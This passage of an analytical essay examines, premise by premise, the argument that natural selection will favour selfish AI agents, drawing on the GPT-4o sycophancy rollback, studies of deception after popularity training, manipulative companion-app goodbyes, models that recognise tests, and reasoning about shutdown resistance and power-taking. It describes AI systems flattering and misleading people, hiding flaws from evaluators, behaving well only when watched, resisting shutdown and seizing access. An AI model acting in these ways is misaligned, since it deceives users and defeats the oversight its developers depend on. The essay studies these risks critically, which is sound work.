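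Access to internal records makes regulators more likely to detect the next violation, even though an investigation is not itself a penalty. Companies can resist, and the California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. It is too early to know whether the penalties will be large enough to change how developers behave. If developers tighten their supervision before any court has ruled, that will be a sign of firms responding to incentives rather than selection, since no firm will have gone out of business.

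### The same step without evolution

Hendrycks later made much the same argument with hardly any biology in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a strategy for governments written with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The paper includes an "erosion of control" among the ways people could lose power to AIs. It cites the 2023 paper and derives this erosion from market pressure. In this argument, each firm has reason to hand over a little more control, and together these decisions lead to a world that people no longer run.

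Their account of an international race resembles the wartime example. They expect that competitors who fear losing may tolerate a double-digit chance of catastrophe. This argument, too, is about what leaders know and want. The indefinite pause on large training runs that Hendrycks called for in November 2026 would remove the same temptation if all competitors observed it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also distinguishes an AI's duties to the public from its duties to its principal, the person or organization it acts for. The 2023 paper mostly treats failures of either kind as selfishness. An agent can serve its principal perfectly and still fail the public, and the two failures have different remedies. Owners will pay for loyal agents themselves, but protecting the public requires something like legal liability, which Hendrycks and colleagues also discuss.

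If the argument works without evolution, Hendrycks could say that selection is a second way to get the same result. That seems right for delegation. Selection matters most when managers don't follow their incentives.

### When firms that refuse go under

Selection adds to the premise when managers refuse loosely constrained agents on principle. Competition can then shrink their firms, as in the hundred-firm example, so constraints weaken across the market even though no manager has changed their mind.

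How quickly this happens depends on how profitable the violations are. Suppose firms using loose agents make up half of an industry and grow 5 percent a year faster than the rest. Their share will reach 62 percent after ten years and 92 percent after fifty. Managers who wanted the profits could have switched to loose agents within months. Selection is faster if strict firms lose money and close, and slower if some customers will pay extra for a law-abiding supplier. If the expected penalty exceeds the gain, the loose firms shrink instead.

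Loosely constrained agents can spread even when their violations lose money on average. Suppose 100 firms have agents that each commit one violation a year, with a gain of $2 million, a 10 percent chance of detection, and a $25 million penalty that closes the firm. The expected penalty is larger than the gain. After five years, however, about 59 of the firms are still in business, and each has made $10 million more than a strict rival. A manager who looks only at these surviving firms will see the higher profits but not the closures, and may loosen constraints too.

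Alchian's economic theory gave imitation a large role. Imitation misleads managers here because they no longer see the firms that failed. This effect depends on the population's history and would vanish if managers knew the true odds. But closures keep removing loosely constrained agents, so these agents spread only if firms copy them faster than closures remove them. Publishing the penalties, with the names of the firms that paid them, would help managers see the whole record.

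### Verdict on the fourth premise

The claim that people will hand over more decisions to AI agents and check them less is well supported, and incentives are enough to explain this change. Competition speeds it up, but a monopolist would also stop checking work that rarely goes wrong.

The claim that agents with weaker constraints win is true only under certain conditions. Incentives and selection both favor such agents when the gain from breaking a rule exceeds the expected penalty, and a few scrupulous firms can't then prevent their spread. If the expected penalty is higher than the gain, both usually favor agents with stricter constraints. Governments can therefore do a lot to keep weakly constrained agents from winning by making violations easier to detect and increasing the penalties.

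Even where the conditions hold, the premise implies that agents will be ruthless toward outsiders on their owners' behalf. Hendrycks needs another reason to expect agents to work against their owners.

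## Deception that pleases customers and deception that passes tests

Deception might be such a reason, because an owner who believes a false report sees no need to replace the agent that wrote it. But the fifth premise, that deception helps an agent spread, covers three different situations. In the first, a chatbot flatters its user, who enjoys it and comes back. In the second, a sales agent misleads customers, which makes money for the company that deploys it. In the third, an agent has a flaw that its developer would remove, but tests fail to reveal it.

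### Flattery and the thumbs-up button

In 2023, Hendrycks predicted sycophancy, in which an AI tells users what they want to hear instead of what would serve them. He pointed out that when people try to reward an AI for being right, they reward it for saying what they think is right. If they are misinformed, training will favor false answers that agree with them.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI recognized the problem by April 27, changed the model's standing instructions that night, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

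OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. It then adjusts the model to favor answers with high scores. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks that several changes that each looked beneficial alone together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

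A small increase in the weight given to user feedback can make a flattering answer outscore an honest one. Suppose the honest answer scores 8 on the main criteria and 5 on user feedback, while the flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If user feedback counts for 30 percent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.1 to 6.9. At 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8.

OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and promised that concerns about a model's behavior could block future launches. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

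This episode arose when one company trained one model toward a goal that included users' approval, and users approved of flattery. It didn't require rival products or many successive versions. The company withdrew the update within days, despite the favorable trial and before competition could have removed it.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how common sycophancy is and whether people prefer it. They gave 11 leading models requests for advice and found that the models endorsed the user's actions 49 percent more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, using only posts where the community had said yes. The models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time. The models also endorsed 47 percent of a set of harmful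 or dishonest actions that included forging a former supervisor's signature.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read either a sycophantic or a critical reply. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Sycophantic replies left people 25 to 62 percent more convinced that they were in the right, and 10 to 28 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet participants rated these replies higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. Neither a neutral tone nor telling participants that the reply came from an AI weakened the effect on their judgment.

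Participants may not have known they were choosing sycophantic replies. Fortune (2026) reports that they rated sycophantic and critical replies as about equally objective. Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, said that even users who recognize flattery don't realize it makes them more self-centered and morally dogmatic.

The experiments measured what people intended to do after one conversation, so they don't show which chatbot people would be using a year later. Someone whose quarrel gets worse after following flattering advice might trust the chatbot less. But the results do show that a developer who watches short-term ratings has a reason to keep sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues call this a perverse incentive, and a monopolist that trained on the same ratings would have it too.

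### Sales pitches, speeches and posts

Flattery misleads the person who rewards it. In sales and politics, a company or candidate can gain by misleading outsiders. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model to win over an audience also makes it less truthful. They gave two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, three tasks:

- **Sales:** write a pitch for an electronics product, based on its Amazon description.
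- **Elections:** write a campaign statement, based on a candidate's biography.
- **Social media:** write a post about a news article.

The instructions for all three tasks told the model to stay faithful to the source.

For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people each picked the one they preferred. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, played all 20, using short character biographies. The researchers then trained the models in two ways. In *rejection fine-tuning*, they discarded the less popular message and trained the model to write more like the other one. In *text feedback*, they also trained it to predict what each simulated person had thought of the two messages, so that it could learn why one was more popular.

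They compared the trained and untrained models on 1,024 new items per task, and used GPT-4o to check the messages for deception and other problems. These are the results for text feedback, which on average produced the larger gains:

| Task | Model | Wins against untrained model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
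| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description never mentioned silicone. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78. Populist language and encouragement of unsafe behavior, which are not necessarily deceptive, also became more common in both models.

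The paper's summary makes the trade-off look steeper. It pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3-point gain raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7 percent, which is within the variation between repeated checks. The largest figure, a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation on social media, does come from the same method as the 7.5-point gain it is paired with. About 49 posts in 1,024 contained invented numbers, up from 17.

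El and Zou also asked 38 people to choose between sales pitches from the trained and untrained Llama models. The participants preferred the trained model's pitches in 520 of 925 choices, or 56 percent, so the gain carried over from simulated customers to real readers.

The increase in deception was less robust. When the researchers described the simulated people only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, the trained models again won more often. Deceptive sales pitches rose by 18 percent on average, but invented figures in campaign statements didn't increase overall. The check for disinformation covered only numbers that weren't in the source.

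The simulated customers also couldn't discover that they had been fooled. They never received the watch case, so they couldn't return it or leave a bad review, and there was effectively no penalty for breaking the rules. El and Zou accept that real users might punish fabricated claims, which would reduce the effect.

The experiment shows that training for popularity can increase deception, but it doesn't show that deception made the messages popular. In the sales task, Llama's deceptive pitches rose by about 0.3 percentage points, while its win rate was 5.9 points above 50%. Even if every additional deceptive pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, deception would account for only about a twentieth of the gain. For Qwen's social media posts, the same calculation attributes at most about two fifths of the gain to deception. Llama's posts became more popular while containing fewer invented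 figures. Unless the checks missed a lot of deception, most of the gain came from something else, such as livelier writing. Under the causal condition that Hendrycks takes from Godfrey-Smith, a trait that merely accompanies success doesn't count as selected.

The result requires an objective but not a population of competing agents. A single model wrote both messages, and a monopolist could use the same training to sell more watch cases. Picking the winning message and training on it meets Lewontin's three conditions, with the messages as the population, so it is natural selection in the minimal sense. But the company that sets up the contest chooses what to reward, and it can change that or add a check for false claims.

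Competition between sellers would add pressure to train this way. If two sellers split the market 56 to 44, the first sells about 27 percent more than the second, which would give the second a strong reason to copy the first seller's methods. But if false claims contribute little to the gain, the second seller could discard deceptive pitches before training and still close most of the gap. Developers can also refuse to help. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on the election task, OpenAI's service rejected the job as unsafe, although it accepted the sales and social media tasks.

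### Flaws that get past a test

Hendrycks's best-known example of passing a test by deception is Volkswagen, which installed software that made its cars run more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road. Volkswagen did this on purpose and profited at the expense of outsiders, so the case resembles the dishonest sales pitch more than a flaw that developers want to remove. More worryingly, he suggests that an AI could learn to recognize a test, behave well until it is over, and act selfishly after its release. He adds that people will be less likely to turn off the few agents that can do this, because those agents will not seem dangerous, so the ability will become more common.

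Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate models. Six hundred are sound, 300 show a flaw, and 100 have the same flaw but conceal it. The developer runs a test that removes 90 percent of the models that show the flaw but only 10 percent of those that conceal it.

| | Before the test | After the test | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 600 | 600 | 60% | 83.3% |
| Openly flawed | 300 | 30 | 30% | 4.2% |
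| Flawed and concealing it | 100 | 90 | 10% | 12.5% |
| Total | 1,000 | 720 | 100% | 100% |

Concealers rise from 10 to 12.5 percent of all candidates, and from 25 to 75 percent of the flawed ones. Nobody wants this increase, but it happens because 90 percent of concealers survive the test, compared with 72 percent of all candidates. Selection causes the increase, and would not if the developer could see which models were concealing the flaw.

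The test was still worth running. It reduced the share of flawed models from 40 percent to under 17 percent, and it removed ten concealers and created none. But the developer may see few failures in a second round and wrongly conclude that few flaws remain, when most of the remaining flaws are the kind that the test misses.

Repeating the same test would lower the concealers' share to 11.8 percent, because a second round would leave 600 sound models, 3 openly flawed ones and 81 concealers. Concealment gives a flawed model an advantage over other flawed models, but not over a sound one. For concealers to overtake sound models, the flaw itself has to help them spread after the test. For example, an agent that reports unfinished work as finished might look more productive. If the 90 concealers spread 10 percent faster than the sound models in each round, they would catch up after about 20 rounds.

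Better tests can reverse the effect. If this test caught more than 30 percent of the concealers, their share of all candidates would fall in the first round. Developers could catch more by examining a model's internal workings and comparing its statements with its beliefs. Hendrycks supports research on this but warns that an agent could honestly believe that a dangerous plan was safe. He cites the biologist Robert Trivers, who argued that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. An agent that is sincerely wrong would pass an honesty check, so developers would also have to test whether its beliefs are true.

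### Where the concealment comes from

Boudry and Friederich object that the argument about concealment is close to circular. An agent that hides its selfish motives to survive a test must already have them, so the test can't explain where they came from. Hendrycks's appendix is open to this objection because in it he assumes that an agent has some selfish traits and then argues that they are hard to remove.

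Boudry and Friederich also say that a truly Darwinian process would have to build up over many generations, with each generation of AIs slightly more selfish than the last and the designers unable to respond effectively at any stage. They know of no compelling reason to expect this. They accept that a single deceptive AI could still cause a catastrophe, but natural selection wouldn't explain it.

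The charge of circularity has a good answer. Selection always depends on some other process to supply new variants, and accidents in training could produce a few agents with hidden flaws. A test can also miss a flaw that the agent has no motive to hide. For example, an agent that goes wrong only in tasks lasting several days will pass an hour-long test, whatever its goals. But this answer means that selection explains only why the flaw survived, while its origin has to be explained by training.

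The demand for a gradual buildup is harder to meet. Hendrycks could reply that designers respond only to flaws they notice, and that hidden traits can pass from one model to the next through training data, as the experiments with number lists showed. Concealers may also differ in skill. Suppose each round of testing catches 10 percent of the remaining concealers in one group of 50 and 2 percent in another group of the same size. After ten rounds, about 17 of the first group and 41 of the second remain, so the better concealers' share has risen from half to 70 percent.

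But the tests have only selected among concealers that already existed. Of the original 100, 58 remain, along with all 600 sound models. Concealment would build up only if new versions included better concealers than any before them and developers kept relying on tests that these could pass. Developers do change their tests, as OpenAI did when it added checks for sycophancy. But they usually do so after somebody notices a failure, and a good concealer makes its failures harder to notice.

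Hendrycks argues from the precedent of human history that societies have punished aggression and deception for thousands of generations without eliminating them, because people restrain themselves when they expect to get caught. This is good evidence that punishment can fail to remove a trait that its bearers can switch on and off, but it doesn't show that punishment makes the trait stronger.

### A model of AIs that design their successors

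The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris has since given the argument a mathematical form. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, imagines AIs that design the next generation of AIs, while people decide how much computing power each design gets. The computing power is the design's fitness. If *y*(*m*) is the amount of program *m* now running, *f*(*m*) its fitness, and *Q*(*n*, *m*) the probability that it designs program *n* as its successor, then

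next amount of *n* = sum over all *m* of *Q*(*n*, *m*) × *f*(*m*) × *y*(*m*)

Harris pictures the possible programs as a tree that branches forever, with no branch leading back to an earlier program, because an AI could design a successor that has little in common with itself.

Fitness does not have to rise in this model. If every program designs exactly one successor, and each successor is worse than the last, people have no better design to choose. Harris therefore adds two assumptions. The first is that fitness has an upper limit. The second, which he calls η-locking, is that every program has at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a locked copy with the same fitness, which then produces only copies of itself. This keeps good designs from being lost, and the locked copies of the fittest ones outgrow everything else. Harris proves that average fitness then approaches the highest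 value that any sequence of designs can reach.

He next divides fitness into two parts that add together:

*f* = *f*<sub>C</sub> + *f*<sub>D</sub>

The first part comes from genuine capability and the second from deceiving the people who evaluate the program. He assumes that the two vary independently, so a deceptive AI is neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. Under these assumptions, evolution maximizes both parts. If capability can contribute at most 10 and deception at most 3, a population can average the maximum total of 13 only if both parts are at their maximum.

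Deception can spread quickly. Suppose half of a population is honest programs with a fitness of 10, and half is equally capable but deceptive programs with a fitness of 13. If the programs only copy themselves, the deceptive ones grow 1.3 times as fast and make up 93 percent of the population after ten generations.

This is the clearest case for selection in the debate over deception. Nobody in the model wants deceptive AIs, and evaluators wouldn't give extra computing power to programs they could recognize as deceptive. The model also includes the buildup over generations that Boudry and Friederich asked for, since successors can be more deceptive than the programs that designed them. But it gets this result partly because people in the model never learn from a deception and change how they evaluate programs. Boudry and Friederich expect that kind of learning to prevent the result.

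The conclusion also depends on the assumption that deception increases fitness. Evolution in the model maximizes the *fitness* that comes from deception, not the amount of deception. If evaluators caught enough lies and withdrew computing power from the liars, *f*<sub>D</sub> could be highest for programs that never lie, and the same proof would then imply that evolution favors honesty. The proof doesn't establish that deception increases fitness, which depends on how well people can detect it.

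Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of by human judgment. Programs would then no longer gain from deceiving human evaluators, though he acknowledges that they might still get high scores in ways nobody intended. This would be a limited improvement. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have been trying mainly to learn how a test was scored, so an agent can do serious harm in pursuit of a score without flattering anyone. Automatic scoring also works better for code than for personal advice, where sycophancy is a serious problem.

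Harris calls the model extremely simplified. Its AIs don't communicate, form alliances or adapt to what people do, and they can't merge designs or reuse parts of earlier ones. His main results describe what happens eventually, so they don't indicate how many generations it would take in real systems.

### Fewer failures and more suspicion

Anthropic's newer models misbehave less often in its safety tests than earlier ones, but they also suspect more often that they are being tested.

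Training may have made the models safer. More capable models would also be better at noticing that a scenario is artificial, so their suspicion could have little to do with their good behavior. But the models may instead behave well because they think somebody is watching. In that case, developers might be approving models whose flaws appear only when the models believe the situation is real.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the tests it mistakes for real use and in none that it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 20 percent of all tests, its overall failure rate on them is 8 percent. If a later version recognizes 80 percent, the rate falls to 2 percent, although the model is no safer.

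Developers can look for this by comparing failure rates in the cases where the model showed no suspicion. In this example, the rate would be 10 percent for both versions, whereas a real improvement would lower it. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a model may have suspicions it doesn't express, and the cases where it shows none may differ from the rest in other ways. More realistic tests and close monitoring after release would provide better evidence. Even if the discouraging reading is right, selection may not have produced the behavior, since a single model could learn in training to be more careful when it expects someone to check its work.

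### Verdict on the fifth premise

Flattery helps chatbots win users' approval, and incentives are enough to explain why they flatter. A developer that trains on users' short-term ratings will tend to get sycophancy even if it has no competitors. The developer can reduce sycophancy by changing what it rewards, although it may lose some users who liked the flattery.

Deception of outsiders also depends on incentives. It is profitable when customers can't check a claim and penalties are low. Training for sales or popularity can increase deception even when nobody asks for it, but the best experiment so far doesn't show that the lies win over the audience.

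Hendrycks is partly right that selection favors **concealment that passes tests**. Imperfect tests make hidden flaws a larger share of the flaws that remain, even though nobody wants that. But something else has to produce the flaws, and there is no good evidence yet that concealment builds up from one generation of AI agents to the next.

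## Agents that are hard to switch off and agents that gather power

An agent that passes a test and is put into use can still be switched off later. The sixth premise is that agents spread more if they preserve themselves and gather power. To support the claim about self-preservation, Hendrycks compares an AI that is easy to deactivate with one so tightly integrated into daily operations that people will probably keep it. He also says that an AI that doesn't preserve itself is "by definition" less likely to propagate.

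He is right about which AI will last longer, but neither AI in the example has to act to preserve itself. A thirty-year-old payroll program does nothing to prevent its removal, but it can be very hard to remove because the company's other systems depend on it.

The claim isn't true by definition either, because an agent's spread depends on how many new copies people make as well as on how long each copy lasts. Suppose 95 percent of an entrenched agent's copies survive each year and people install 10 new copies for every 100 in use, so the total grows by 5 percent a year. Only 80 percent of a rival's copies survive, but buyers like being able to drop it, so they install 40 new copies for every 100, and the total grows by 20 percent a year. Nature has similar cases, such as Pacific salmon, which die after spawning once. Hendrycks accepts the general point in his appendix, where he writes that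 selfishness doesn't always imply self-preservation, because an agent might sacrifice itself to save similar agents.

### Four reasons an agent stays in use

The company that deploys an agent may keep it because replacing it costs too much. If a better agent would save $30,000 a year, but the switch would cost $100,000 in new software and training, a manager who looks three years ahead will stay with the old one. The developer may design the product to make leaving expensive, so that it keeps its customers. Users may grow fond of the agent and object to losing it. The agent itself may also act to prevent people from switching it off.

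Only the agent's own efforts to keep running are selfish in the ordinary sense. The other three causes would keep an agent running even if it were indifferent to its future, and all three depend on what people want or what they would lose by making a change.

Selection can add to the effect of switching costs. Suppose companies start with 100 agents that are easy to remove and 100 that are entrenched, and each year they drop 40 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second. After three years, about 22 of the easily removed agents and 73 of the entrenched ones remain. The entrenched share has risen from 50 to 77 percent, even if no company wanted to be locked in.

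But entrenchment often depends more on the agent's position in a company than on its design. If another company installs an exact copy, nothing there depends on it yet, so it is as easy to remove as any other new agent. Entrenchment can build up over many versions only if something in the design causes it, such as a file format that no rival can read. Developers can add such features on purpose, in response to incentives, or keep them without noticing that they are why customers stay.

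### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which had been the default for most users. The software developer Simon Willison called the loss of GPT-4o the biggest single complaint about the launch (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). Within days, OpenAI restored the model for paying users amid a backlash that included canceled subscriptions (Ticong, 2025, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*). Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called the removal "a miss" and was surprised by users' "level of attachment" (Heath, 2025, *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*).

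Hendrycks had predicted something like this in 2023. He warned that people who rely on AIs for their social and emotional needs would tend to resist deactivating them, even if the AIs were becoming dangerous in other ways.

GPT-4o stayed available for six months after OpenAI restored it. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. So both the effort of switching and attachment to the model had kept it in use. By January 2026 only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, and OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on February 13. If that figure counts everyone who uses ChatGPT, it understates demand among the paying users, who were the only ones able to choose GPT-4o.

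Business customers could use GPT-4o in their customized chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Outside developers can still build on it, but OpenAI plans to shut down the remaining standard versions on January 14, 2027. It will shut down customers' fine-tuned versions, which are GPT-4o's descendants on its platform, at the same time as the models they are based on.

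Some users are still campaigning for GPT-4o. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes one campaigner's October 7 proposal that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The campaigner compares this to keeping the finished dish without asking for the recipe. If OpenAI agreed, anyone with enough hardware could run GPT-4o, and OpenAI could no longer withdraw it.

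Caswell (2026) explains in *Where do old AI models go when they die?* that retired models are seldom deleted. Some keep running behind the scenes, and at least one company puts its old models in storage. A stored model has survived, but it doesn't spread unless somebody takes it out of storage.

Users wanted GPT-4o back, and OpenAI wanted to keep them as customers. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the model did anything to save itself. Its warmth prolonged its use, which made that warmth selfish in the sense of helping the model spread, though not in the ordinary sense.

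OpenAI did pass on the trait that users liked. It says their feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which have improved personalities and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. This is natural selection in the minimal sense, with OpenAI choosing what to retain. But the new models didn't inherit users' attachment to GPT-4o along with its warmth, and GPT-5.1 lasted only about four months in ChatGPT. OpenAI also cited the improvements as a reason it could now retire GPT-4o. A model becomes easier to replace when its developer can copy the quality that people are attached to.

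### Companion apps that plead with users to stay

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or sources of emotional support. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and judged whether each reply used emotional manipulation, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something.

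The rates were 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai, an average of 37.4 percent. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

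| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further time | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints at something more to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Pretends to hold the user back | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving early | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Says that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |

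All five manipulative replies kept people longer. According to the paper's summary, they produced up to 14 times more engagement, a ratio that is large because people who got a neutral reply sent almost no further messages. The most effective reply kept people about 80 seconds longer. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra engagement. Among the people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. In a third experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

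The companies have an obvious reason to want this result, because they earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, which all benefit from longer use. Flourish is a public benefit corporation focused on wellness, and was the only one of the six without paid extras. That fits an explanation based on incentives, but one exception is weak evidence. The audit also doesn't show whether anyone wrote or rewarded the manipulative lines. A model playing a needy partner might have learned them from fiction.

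The study also doesn't show that any trait was inherited because it worked, since the researchers didn't follow the apps through successive versions. The mix of tactics suggests that neither the companies nor selection had refined them much. Hinting that the companion had more to say kept people longest and didn't make them more inclined to quit, yet it appeared in only 15.5 percent of the manipulative replies. Complaints about leaving early appeared in 34 percent, and suggestions that leaving would hurt the companion in 21 percent. If later versions dropped these two tactics and used more hints, that would be evidence that the apps were adapting, though managers might have made the change after reading the same study.

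Keeping a user in a conversation is also different from keeping an agent in service. A company can put a new model behind the same character, and tactics that make people want to quit more may shorten the agent's use in the long run.

### Why almost any goal is a reason to keep running

An agent's own efforts to continue need a different explanation. The usual one is instrumental convergence, the idea that staying active and gaining resources help with almost any goal. Suppose an agent needs ten days to finish a task, and each day there is a 5 percent chance that someone will switch it off. Its chance of finishing is about 60 percent. Reducing the daily risk to 1 percent would raise that to about 90 percent, whether the agent is looking for a malaria vaccine or making paperclips. More money or computing power would usually help in both cases too.

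The calculation would hold for a lone agent, so it doesn't depend on selection. Someone can end up with an agent that resists being switched off without wanting one, just by giving it a goal that it can't achieve once it is off.

The argument has limits. At the same daily risk, an agent with an hour's work has a 99.8 percent chance of finishing, so it has almost nothing to gain from resisting shutdown. Resistance may also backfire. In the ten-day example, if trying to lower the risk has more than about a one in three chance of getting the agent shut down at once, the agent is more likely to finish by leaving the off-switch alone. Most importantly, the conclusion depends on the agent's goal. If the goal is to do what its owner wants, and the owner wants it to stop, continuing would fail that goal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, whom Boudry and Friederich quote, predicted a strong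 drive toward self-preservation in AIs "unless they are explicitly constructed otherwise".

An agent that defies its owner to finish a task is selfish in the ordinary sense, because it puts its own continued operation first. It would not be selfish by Boudry and Friederich's test, which is whether survival is one of the agent's unconditional goals. The difference matters in practice because an agent whose only goal is to finish its task has no reason to object to being switched off afterwards.

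Hendrycks's version, fitness convergence, does rely on selection. He imagines AIs that can edit their own values, some of which come to value their own spread above everything else and displace the rest. But instrumental convergence gives an agent a reason not to make that edit. An agent that wants to cure malaria would expect less progress against malaria if it stopped caring about the disease. The first agents to value only their own spread would therefore probably arise by accident or by someone's design, and they would take over only if people had lost control of which agents get copied.

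### Power that owners grant and power that agents take

Hendrycks thinks power helps an agent spread in two ways. It makes the agent more useful to its owner. It also lets the agent persuade or coerce people to keep using it, which the owner would not welcome.

A shop might give its purchasing agent a budget of $10,000 a month, find that it buys well, and raise the budget to $100,000. The agent gains power because the owner expects to benefit, and the owner can lower the budget again. An agent takes power when it obtains money or access that its owner has refused, or keeps it after the owner has withdrawn permission. If California's complaint against OpenAI is accurate, the agents that gained administrator-level access to the company's critical systems took power in this sense.

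Power given to an agent can gradually become hard to take back. After the shop's owner has delegated enough tasks to an agent, each for sensible reasons, the shop may have nobody left who knows the suppliers. Hendrycks compares agents to departments in a large company, which have an incentive to make everyone else dependent on them and can gain enough power to harm the company. Departments behave this way because the people in them want to keep their jobs and budgets. An agent would need goals of its own to create this dependence deliberately, but an owner can become dependent without any effort by the agent.

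As long as owners can remove their agents, selection tends to work against agents that take power, because an owner who notices will usually remove them. The danger is an agent that takes power unnoticed until its owner can no longer remove it. That would result from one agent's planning and its owner's failure to notice, and wouldn't require many generations of selection.

Hendrycks's appendix also weakens the general claim that power-seeking helps agents spread. He writes that an agent that tries to hoard power and resources "may not survive", and might do better to use some of them to create other agents that can help it. He notes that elephants evolve to be much smaller and less powerful in places without predators. On this account, power, like body size, helps in some environments and is a burden in others. To predict whether AI agents will seek power, we therefore need to know how power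 would help and hinder them where they are used.

### Models that must accept shutdown

Developers are starting to write down how they want agents to respond to shutdown and human control. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models, which Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) links to growing concern in the industry about keeping control of future AI. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that Microsoft intends the 37-page draft to guide model development from 2027. Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026).

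The rule about failing tasks addresses the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, because an agent has much less reason to avoid being switched off if it ranks finishing its work below obeying its overseers. The draft is also evidence about incentives, since Microsoft sells AI agents and still wants them to stop when told. Boudry and Friederich argue that breeders can select for docility and obedience as easily as for strength, and most owners would want an off-switch that works.

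But the draft describes what Microsoft wants, and the company had not yet used it in training. Only tests of the finished models can show whether they comply. Even full compliance would deal only with the agent's own efforts to avoid being shut down. A hospital could still be unable to switch off an agent that would shut down instantly on request, because nobody there could do the work without it.

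### Verdict on the sixth premise

Agents that are hard to replace, or that people love, tend to stay in use. The incentives of deployers, developers and users are enough to explain this, and selection can strengthen the tendency by removing agents that are easier to drop. There is little evidence so far that new versions inherit the ability to stay in use. Copying the trait that people loved in GPT-4o helped OpenAI retire that model.

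If an agent itself resisted shutdown, the resistance would come from its goals. Instrumental convergence makes such resistance plausible in capable agents with long tasks, and would even if evolution had nothing to do with AI. As long as people control which agents they keep and can tell which ones stop when told, selection should mostly favor those that do.

Similarly, owners' incentives explain the power they grant an agent, but the agent's own goals would have to explain any power it deliberately takes from them. Hendrycks hasn't shown that selection favors taking power from owners who can still switch the agent off.

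## Whether human choice restrains natural selection or serves it

Much of the reassurance so far has depended on owners dropping agents that cheat them and developers retraining models that flatter too much. Premise 7 denies that people can go on doing this. Hendrycks thinks that competition dictates most of their choices, and that natural selection will therefore shape AI agents whatever people prefer.

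### Why Hendrycks drops the distinction

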